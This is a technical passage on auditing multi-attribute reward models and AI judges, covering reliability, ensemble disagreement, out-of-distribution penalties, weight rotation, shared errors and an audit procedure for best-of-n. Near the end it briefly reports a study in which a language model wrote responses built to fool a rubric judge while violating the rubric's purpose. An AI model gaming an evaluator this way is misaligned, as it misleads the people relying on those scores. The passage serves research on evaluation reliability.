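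As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, $\rho_K$ measures "reproducibility rather than correctness", so they rely on human experts to show that the remaining verdicts are accurate. On PRBench, their main judge's agreement with the experts rose from 72% to 96%. The gate can't explain all of this rise, because it removed only 15% of the verdicts, while cases where one passed a response and the other failed it fell from 28% of all verdicts to 2%. The experts' labels may also have changed, because their instructions differed between the two methods and included an extra "drop" option for the gated one.

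RAR² checks each rubric separately, which isn't enough for an unusual weighting. In the earlier example of two scores with independent errors, each score has a reliability of 0.80 and would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.29. Dropping a rubric also changes the weighting the user asked for. If a gate removes verbosity from a weighting of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, the selector maximises helpfulness alone.

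A developer can apply the same idea to the weighted score instead. Judge every response $K$ times, and compute the weighted score separately for each run. Let $V$ be the variance between runs for the same response, averaged over responses, and let $M$ be the variance of the responses' average scores within a prompt. The estimated reliability at this weighting is

$$1 - \frac{V}{K M}$$

Computing the totals first matters because a judge's errors on two attributes in the same run may cancel or add. The estimate is rough for a single prompt and can be negative, so averaging $V$ and $M$ over many prompts before dividing is better. The estimate is also optimistic because it counts any mistake the judge makes on every run as a real difference between responses.

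### Disagreement between reward models

Heads that always return the same score can still disagree with another reward model's heads. Developers often train several copies of a reward model that differ only in their random starting values or the order of the training data. The copies should agree where the training data determine the score, but each may extrapolate differently elsewhere.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward models with several attributes. Each head in its model, URM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. The standard deviation is meant to capture how much human ratings vary. A group of three such models, called URME, adds a measure of uncertainty in the models themselves, based on how much their outputs differ.

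They measure uncertainty in three ways. For a single URM, they add up the variances of all the attributes. For the group of URMs, they use either the largest gap between the models' weighted scores or the size of the largest covariance matrix. Only the gap depends on the weights. The other two measures give a response the same uncertainty under every weighting, which can be badly misleading.

Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows.

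| | Helpfulness scores | Verbosity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 60, 70, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Response B | 60, 70, 80 | 60, 50, 40 |

The models disagree equally about both responses on each attribute, with a standard deviation of 10. For response A, the model that gives the highest helpfulness score also gives the highest verbosity score. For response B, it gives the lowest. The weighted scores then differ sharply in how much they vary:

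| Weights on helpfulness and verbosity | A, weighted scores | A, standard deviation | B, weighted scores | B, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 72, 86, 100 | 14 | 84, 86, 88 | 2 |
| 0.8 and −0.6 | 24, 26, 28 | 2 | 12, 26, 40 | 14 |

Reversing the sign of the verbosity weight swaps which response looks safe and which looks doubtful. Adding the attributes' variances gives 200 in all four cases. Multiplying each variance by the square of its weight before adding, which is correct for independent attributes, gives a standard deviation of 10 in all four.

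The right calculation combines each model's attribute scores into a weighted score first, then takes the standard deviation across models. If $D$ is the covariance matrix of the attribute scores across models for one response and $w$ is the vector of weights, the result is $\sqrt{w^\top D w}$. Once the attribute scores exist, trying another weighting takes almost no computation.

Lou and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent because a multi-attribute model disentangles them. Their training dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't support this assumption, because the errors in its helpfulness and correctness ratings must be correlated.

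Three models are also too few for five attributes. The differences between their three lists of scores span at most two dimensions, so for any given response, some weightings make all three models agree exactly, even if they are all wrong. An unusual weighting can therefore look safe only because the group of models is small.

The missing zero point causes another problem for heads trained on preference pairs. One copy may score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than another copy, which looks like disagreement but can't affect best-of-n. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, recommends a training penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. A selector can also subtract each model's average score over a prompt's candidates before comparing the models.

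Disagreement carries useful information. URM and URME were both more uncertain about numerical calculations, which Lou and colleagues used as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, and accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose when they discarded uncertain cases. Reinforcement learning without an uncertainty penalty produced a model that beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons. Penalising uncertain responses raised this figure at all three thresholds tested. But Lou and colleagues combined the attributes with standard weights or a gating network, so these results don't show whether disagreement can identify a bad weighting.

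Later work suggests the method is less dependable. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, using models of up to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models tended to be more overconfident. All the models give a single overall score, and the comparison doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates improve a language model trained with them.

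One of the two other methods takes little compute because it keeps the network frozen and estimates the uncertainty of a single linear head from the head's training data. The estimate is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the network's representation of the response and $H$ summarises the training examples. If a developer fits several attribute heads by least squares to the same rated responses, the weights multiply every response's uncertainty by the same factor, so the method flags the same responses under every weighting. In that case, it can't show that a response is safe to score for helpfulness plus verbosity but not for helpfulness minus verbosity.

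Ensembles can also require little compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and one pass through the network gives all ten scores. But the heads all use the same internal representation, so if it lacks the information needed to tell a concise answer from an incomplete one, none of them can make that distinction.

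Even separate judges tend to make similar mistakes. If $J$ judges have equally large errors that correlate at $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. On maths problems with 32 candidates each, averaging five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge. It also reduced the amount by which scores overstated quality. None of the alternatives they tried, such as taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, clearly selected better answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the candidates was right only 3% of the time, however, so the test had little power to detect differences.

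### Distance from familiar responses

Several copies of a reward model can agree about a response unlike anything in their training data. A more direct check is to measure how unusual the response is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a penalty they call caution:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation $T(x,y)$ of a response at one of its layers.
2. Train a smaller network $P$ to reproduce that representation, using ordinary responses from the language model. This needs prompts but no ratings.
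3. For each new candidate, measure the error $\alpha(x,y) = \|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$. The error should be small for familiar kinds of response and large for unusual ones.
4. Select the response with the highest value of $r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$, where $r$ is the reward score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested it on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. The other two test sets are MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the selector picks from 512 candidates.

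| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward score with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward score alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, so the penalty prevented a decline. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. Using the reward score therefore made selection worse on those sets, and the penalty only partly offset this.

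Some of the penalty's benefit may come from format. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model. Adding the penalty dropped it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. The penalty doesn't measure correctness, but correct answers to these problems may be more likely to look familiar.

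The small network must not reproduce the reward model's representations too well. A larger version reproduced them more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it could also reproduce unusual representations. The choice of representation also matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with that of an untrained random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

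The distance $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the weights, but the responses that a selector keeps do. To check a weighting, a developer can run the selector on a few hundred prompts and compare the average distance of the kept responses with that of all candidates. A much larger gap with a weight of −0.6 on verbosity than with the usual weights would show that the selector is choosing responses the heads may not handle well. Training the small network on the responses that people rated, such as those in HelpSteer2, would be better than training it on the language model's ordinary output, because a response can be typical of a language model and still be unlike anything the raters saw.

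Subtracting the penalty from a weighted score takes more care because the score's spread changes with the weighting. In the earlier two-score example, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.85 and the difference has one of 0.75, so the same $\lambda$ would make the penalty about two and a half times as strong relative to the difference. The developer should rescale the weighted score or choose a new $\lambda$ for each weighting.

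A strong penalty can also work against the purpose of an unusual weighting. Someone who asks a wordy model for very short answers wants responses that are unusual for that model, and the penalty would push the selector back towards wordy ones. Yu and colleagues tested single scores on problems with one right answer, where this conflict hardly arises. A short distance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a head that overrates long answers can do so even when those answers are typical of the model.

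### Rotating the weights

Few users know their weights exactly. Someone who sets 0.8 and −0.6 would probably accept 0.75 and −0.66. If the selected response changes between the two settings, the choice depends on a distinction the user may not have intended.

A developer can check whether small changes in the weighting direction change the winner without running any model again. The developer reuses the candidates' attribute scores, turns the direction by 5 or 10 degrees each way, recomputes the weighted scores and counts how often the winner changes. For two responses and two attributes, the angle at which the winner changes can be calculated from the scores. In the eczema example, a turn of just over 3 degrees reverses the choice.

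In decision analysis, *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) calculates the share of possible weightings that makes each option the best. Across all weightings between pure helpfulness and pure brevity, measured by angle, the long list of eczema remedies scores highest for 37% and the spiritual advice for 63%. A result like this would alert a developer that something is missing from the weights, since hardly anyone would want the spiritual advice.

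*SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) allows both the weights and the options' scores to be uncertain. For reward models, a developer could repeatedly draw at random a weighting near the user's and one of several reward models, and record which response scores highest each time. If one response wins nearly every draw, its top ranking depends little on small changes in the weights or on which reward model is used.

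The chosen response can change even when the scores before and after a change in weighting are highly correlated. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.98, about what Mao and colleagues found after a 5-degree turn, still means that the choice between two random responses flips about 6% of the time. With 16 candidates, the winner changes more often, because the top few tend to have similar scores. Some of these changes are harmless, such as when two nearly identical responses swap places, so it helps to record both how often the winner changes and how far the new winner scores below the old one under the original weighting.

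A choice between two responses can stay the same across weightings because a score is wrong, and a larger error can make the wrong choice more stable. Suppose both responses score 30 for verbosity. One correctly scores 70 for helpfulness, while the other scores 90 but should score 50. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, the overrated response wins by 16 points, and it wins under every other weighting that puts positive weight on helpfulness. If the helpfulness head had overrated it by only 21 points, it would have scored 71, and a small difference in verbosity could have changed the result.

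### Errors that every scorer shares

These checks can all miss an error that the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by 20 points, repeating the judgments gives the same scores, the judges agree with one another, and a small change in the weights rarely affects the outcome. Confident answers are common enough to look familiar.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores can't reveal such an error. Write judge $j$'s score for a response as

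$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is the judge's constant offset for the prompt, and $e_j$ is the judge's error on this response. Now add any amount $h$ to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores stay exactly the same, and so does everything calculated from them. Three judges who give a response 79, 80 and 81 may be right about an excellent response, or they may all be 30 points too high about a mediocre one. The same argument holds for each attribute score and for any weighted sum.

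Low disagreement can even accompany high risk. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u$. For $J$ judges, the error variance of their average and their expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The table shows two groups of five judges whose individual errors are equally large.

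| Shared variance | Independent variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The average of the judges who agree most is much less accurate. Afrin and Shihab also give an upper limit, valid for any fixed weights, on how much the selected response's score overstates its quality. But the formula requires the variance of the whole error, including the shared part, which can't be calculated from disagreement.

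Attribute heads can share errors in many ways. Copies trained on HelpSteer2 all learn from the same raters' scores, so they all inherit any halo effect in them. The weights determine how much these shared errors matter, as they do for other errors.

These checks can also miss mistakes made outside the network, such as reading the wrong output of a reward model, which Mao and colleagues may have done for verbosity. Despite such a mistake, scoring the responses again would give identical results, copies of the model with the same output order would probably agree, and the weighted scores would still change smoothly as the weights rotate.

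## Checks against edited responses and outside judges

When a reward model's own scores are used to judge the responses it selected, any error that helped a response win also inflates its measured quality. Scoring the winners with a second reward model may not provide an independent check, because the second model can make the same mistakes.

### Why held-out ratings are not enough

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in research on pricing, healthcare and similar decisions. Researchers fit a model to past decisions, use it to find better ones, and then estimate the improvement with the same model or another one. In ten years of the journal *Management Science*, Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers reporting such improvements. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same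 model that had chosen the decisions. The papers that defended this practice mostly argued that their model was accurate on test data, stable when retrained, or well calibrated. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data.

Even when all these defences hold, a large false gain is still possible. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, then falls to zero at the maximum dose of 1. Suppose the outcome peaks at 100 at a dose of 0.99. A straight line fitted through the origin explains 96% of the variance, but it predicts the best outcome, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to new data would be almost identical, so it would confirm the prediction.

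The other example involves regularisation, a common way of keeping a model's coefficients stable by shrinking them. In it, refugees' job prospects depend on a personal characteristic and not on which of two towns they live in. Nearly all past refugees went to town B, so the data can't show whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in B, and the model splits the effect between the two explanations. Its predictions are good for B but include only half the true effect for town A. Assignments based on the model then send people with poor prospects to A, where it underestimates their disadvantage, and it predicts a gain that doesn't exist. Models trained on separate samples all split the effect in the same way.

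Reward heads could make similar errors on kinds of responses that raters rarely saw. If few of the rated answers are both short and complete, two heads trained on separate halves of the ratings may both score short answers as incomplete.

These examples are consistent with the earlier result that joint calibration prevents the winner's curse, because that result requires calibration at every combination of scores among the candidates. The straight line is badly miscalibrated for the top 1% of doses, although this barely affects its average error.

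Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. They generated the outcomes so that no assignment could improve on random placement. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still predicted employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% that published studies report for real programmes. Retraining the models on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of model and none of it for another. The simulation shows that this method of evaluation would indicate success whether or not the real programmes work, but it doesn't show that they fail.

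A more reliable method uses only the cases in which the past decision happened to match the new one. It is unbiased if past assignments were random with known probabilities, but very noisy when there are many options. Reward-model developers have an easier problem because, although nobody can send the same refugee to two cities, a developer can generate any response a selector would choose and ask someone to rate it.

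### Degrading one quality at a time

One way to get outside evidence is to change a response in a known way and see which scores move. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Chaokun Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a reward model that has five heads: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They trained the heads on 1–5 ratings from two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash.

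The researchers took 200 good responses and had DeepSeek-4.1-flash write five versions of each, degrading one quality per version. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The table shows how far each head's average score fell.

| Degraded quality | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
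| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 |

The targeted head's score fell the most in every row, and it fell for at least 87.5% of the responses in each set. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that the heads distinguish the five qualities, but the other heads' scores also fell a lot. On average, a non-targeted head's score fell 61% as far as the targeted head's. When clarity got worse, the compliance score fell 92% as far as the clarity score.

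The table can serve as an estimate of the leakage matrix $L$. Let row $k$ of $\Delta$ hold the score drops after edit $k$, and let row $k$ of $D$ hold the true drops in the five qualities. Then

$$\Delta = D L^\top$$

If each edit changes only its target, $D$ has zeros off the diagonal. Dividing row $k$ by its diagonal entry then gives the effect of quality $k$ on every head, relative to its effect on its own head. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the clarity edits may have been more severe than the accuracy edits.

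The same numbers show how a weighted score would respond to each edit. Suppose someone wants clear answers that ignore instructions, perhaps to train a detector, and sets weights of 0.71 on clarity and −0.71 on compliance. Degrading clarity should lower the weighted score by 0.66, but it lowers it by only 0.05 because the compliance score falls almost as far as the clarity score. Degrading fidelity, which has no weight, raises the weighted score by 0.06. With weights of 0.71 on both clarity and compliance, degrading clarity lowers the weighted score by 1.27, and the leakage looks like extra sensitivity to clarity.

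Some of this apparent leakage may reflect real changes in the other qualities. A muddled answer can fail to follow instructions, and the reviewers checked only that each edit *primarily* affected its target. Independent ratings of all five qualities before and after each edit would give an estimate of $D$, and $L^\top = D^{-1}\Delta$ would then separate side effects from leakage. DeepSeek-4.1-flash also supplied half of the training ratings, so the heads may respond well partly because the edits and those ratings reflect the same model's standard of clarity. Every edit made a good response worse, so the test can't show how the heads respond to improvements or to responses that were poor to begin with.

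### Judges that miss real changes

An outside judge needs a similar test before anyone relies on it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties together: invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge can get a perfect score on either one by never changing its verdict or by always changing it, but it then scores zero on the other.

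The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Meaningful edits made a claim broader, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins", or more confident, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the format, tone or word order. Three people labelled every pair without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept 246 meaningful and 96 harmless edits on which most labels matched the intention. Two types of harmless edit dropped out because the annotators disagreed about whether added detail changed a claim.

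The researchers set a threshold on each judge's graded score that kept the judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher. Across seven judges, invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity, the share of meaningful changes detected, averaged 0.319. Sensitivity ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Judges detected 21% of deleted hedges and 45% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all". All seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better, and the test covered only one kind of fault, overstated claims.

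An edit can be meaningful under one weighting and harmless under another. For example, an edit that raises helpfulness by 3 points and verbosity by 4 increases the weighted score by 4.8 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, but leaves it unchanged when they are 0.8 and −0.6. A developer therefore has to sort the edits into meaningful and harmless again for each weighting.

Agreement with a public benchmark is a weak substitute for such tests. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given two responses, the predictors picked the one the benchmark labelled better 55% of the time on RM-Bench, 62% on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Guessing would give 50%. The predictors did barely better than chance on HelpSteer2, which rates responses individually.

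On RewardBench, choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. NVIDIA found its recommended weights for the HelpSteer2 models by searching for high RewardBench accuracy, so the penalty on verbosity may partly reflect the benchmark's tendency to favor shorter responses. If so, RewardBench is a poor test of whether a larger penalty is safe.

### Several attributes and several raters

Edits show how scores respond to deliberate changes. Ordinary responses can be checked with a method from psychology that uses only correlations. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.

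The table below applies this to two attributes and two raters, a reward model and a panel of people. All the numbers are invented.

| | Model: helpfulness | Model: verbosity | People: helpfulness | People: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: helpfulness | (1.00) | | | |
| Model: verbosity | 0.55 | (1.00) | | |
| People: helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.83) | |
| People: verbosity | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

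The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1. The reward model's reliabilities are still 1.00 because it gives the same text the same score every time.

The model's scores correlate moderately with people's ratings of helpfulness (0.60) and verbosity (0.50). Both figures are higher than the correlations between one source's helpfulness scores and the other's verbosity scores (0.45 and 0.30), which is a good sign. But the model's verbosity score correlates more strongly with its own helpfulness score (0.55) than with people's verbosity ratings, while people's ratings of the two attributes correlate only weakly (0.20). So the model's two scores share something that people's ratings don't, and the 0.45 correlation suggests that helpfulness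 leaks into the verbosity head.

The table also predicts how well the two raters will agree under any weighting. Let $M$ and $P$ be the correlations within the model's scores and within the people's ratings, with ones on their diagonals, and let $B$ be the correlations between the two raters. If all the scores have the same spread, the weighted scores correlate at

$$\frac{w^\top B\, w}{\sqrt{(w^\top M w)(w^\top P w)}}$$

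This gives 0.68 for weights of 0.8 and 0.6, but only 0.33 for 0.8 and −0.6. Noise in the human ratings lowers both figures, the second more than the first, so a fair comparison would correct for it first. The prediction also applies only to ordinary responses, not to those a selector picks.

If a head's scores agree poorly with people's judgments, the network may lack the relevant information, or the head may be using it badly. The MRMBench benchmark from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps to distinguish these cases. It trains a simple classifier on a frozen reward model's internal representation to predict a label for each of six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels for the last five come from HelpSteer. High accuracy on verbosity means that a better verbosity head is possible without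 retraining the network, but not that the existing head is good.

No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions, but some of the accuracies are hard to interpret. On the easier version, five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that the classifiers nearly always gave the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also trained language models with ten of their own reward models. For each dimension, accuracy on MRMBench correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate on that dimension. But the ten reward models came from two base models and differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on. Differences in overall quality would produce these correlations even if the separate dimensions made no difference. In another experiment, they skipped training examples whose representations were far from the benchmark's groups of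 labelled responses. This raised the win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### Quality among the highest scores

For best-of-n, a developer needs to know whether quality still rises with the score at the very top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a curve $Q(u)$, the average true quality of responses at percentile $u$ of the scores for their prompt. The average quality of best-of-n is

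$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $nu^{n-1}$ puts more weight on the highest percentiles. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can't change direction more often than $Q$ does. They summarise the top of the curve by the tail excess, the average quality of the highest-scoring responses minus that of all responses.

They calculated the tail excess for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt and treating the top four as the tail. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on a code-generation test. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three other reward models, choosing at random was better than best-of-n from the start. One of them was Nemotron-340B, probably the five-attribute NVIDIA model described earlier.

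Gui and colleagues then used half of the prompts to set a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to test it. In the six problem cases, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. The tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a limit would help. They scored 0.983 and 0.972 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, and the difference could be due to chance. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail excess also shows which numbers of candidates are risky.

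The method requires responses whose quality someone has checked, and a pool of 32 responses can't show what happens with 1,000. A developer also has to repeat the method for each weighting, but can recompute $Q$ without collecting more ratings if people have already rated every response in the pool on every attribute.

### An audit for one weighting

Few developers have a fully rated pool, but they can test one unusual weighting with a moderate number of new ratings. The audit below combines the methods above to compare the unusual weighting with a usual one whose scores the developer already has reason to trust.

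1. Choose 200 prompts that played no part in training. Generate 16 responses to each and compute their attribute scores.
2. For each of the two weightings, take the top response to every prompt, one of the next three at random, and one of the remaining 12 at random.
3. Have judges rate each attribute separately, without seeing the scores, the weights or the ratings of other attributes.
4. Multiply the ratings by the weights and add them up to get each response's judged value.
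5. Subtract each prompt's average from the judged values and the weighted scores, and regress the first on the second.

The slope is the change in judged value per point of weighted score. If the judges use the same scale as the heads and the scores are jointly calibrated, the slope should be close to 1 under both weightings. Subtracting the averages keeps differences between prompts out of the slope. A slope is better than a correlation here because choosing responses by their scores distorts the correlation but doesn't bias the slope if the relationship is linear.

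In the earlier example of two scores with independent errors, the expected slopes are 0.88 for equal weights and 0.29 for opposite weights. If the judges are about as noisy as the heads, the standard errors would be about 0.02 and 0.04, so 200 prompts are enough to distinguish the slopes. The audit would require rating up to 1,200 responses. Rating only the top two responses to each prompt would take less work but be much less precise, because their scores are close together.

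The developer should decide in advance which results would make them stop trusting the scores. A reasonable rule is to stop treating the weighted score as a measurement if the whole 95% interval for its slope lies below half of the usual weighting's slope. If the interval also includes zero, the developer should stop selecting with that weighting, because there is no evidence that higher scores mean better responses. The one-half threshold is a judgment call, and a riskier use would justify a stricter one. In the example, the slope of 0.29 fails the first test but passes the second, so the developer could keep selecting with those weights but shouldn't trust the predicted gains.

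The developer should compare the top response separately with the middle one, which is drawn from the next three, because the overall slope may look acceptable even when quality falls at the top. If judges rate the top response lower on average than the middle one, the developer should select from fewer candidates.

A good overall slope can also hide a fault in one head. In the earlier case, the verbosity head adds half a point for each point of helpfulness, and the weights are 0.447 for helpfulness and −0.894 for verbosity. If the true attributes correlate at 0.5 and there is no noise, the overall slope is 0.75, even though helpfulness has no effect on selection. Regressing each attribute on the weighted score reveals the problem. For each extra point of weighted score, the verbosity head's score falls by 1.40 points, while the judges' verbosity rating falls by only 1.12. For helpfulness,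 the head's slope matches the judges'.

The same judges should rate both sets of responses. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI judges rated language models' responses to people seeking support. For guidance and informativeness, the judges ranked the models with a consistency of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When their absolute ratings also had to match, agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.92. A judge who uses only half of the scale halves both slopes, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But if the judge compresses only verbosity ratings, the ratio changes, so each attribute's scale needs checking against human ratings first.

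### When the judge shares the selector's errors

An outside judge is useful only if its mistakes differ from the selector's. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the weighted score, and suppose the judge repeats a share $f$ of the heads' errors. The expected slope then rises from $\rho$ to

$$\rho + f(1-\rho)$$

| Share of errors repeated | Slope, equal weights | Slope, opposite weights |
|---|---|---|
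| None | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Half | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Errors that the judge shares with the heads make a weighting look more reliable than it is, and the effect is larger for less reliable weightings. If the judge repeats half of the heads' errors, the opposite weights no longer fail the first test, although the responses are no better. Failing the audit is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. Shared errors of this kind can only raise the slope, so a low slope is a sign of an unreliable weighting even if the judge is biased.

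Using several judges doesn't solve this if they all make the same mistake. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write responses meant to score well on a rubric while violating its purpose. Rewriting the rubrics reduced the share of these responses that fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement between judges hardly changed (from 0.531 to 0.519). Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how easy a judge is to fool. Judges can also differ for reasons unrelated to the scores, as GPT-4o-mini and Claude did when they evaluated RPS.

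Human ratings of part of the sample are a useful safeguard against bias in AI judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses AI judges for all 2,500 responses but treats human ratings of 300 as the main standard, because AI judges may share biases with the models they rate. It also bars judges from rating models made by their own provider. For reward heads, it matters more whether the judge also supplied the training ratings, so GPT-4 would be a poor judge of heads trained on its UltraFeedback ratings.

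Human raters may not be independent either, because new raters who follow HelpSteer2's guidelines may show the same halo effect as the original ones. Where possible, the developer can avoid this with checks that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as running a program to see whether it works. For other attributes, the developer can slip edited pairs with known differences into the audit, such as a complete answer and the same answer with a necessary step removed. If the judges rate both versions equally, a high slope from those judges is not a reason to trust the scores.
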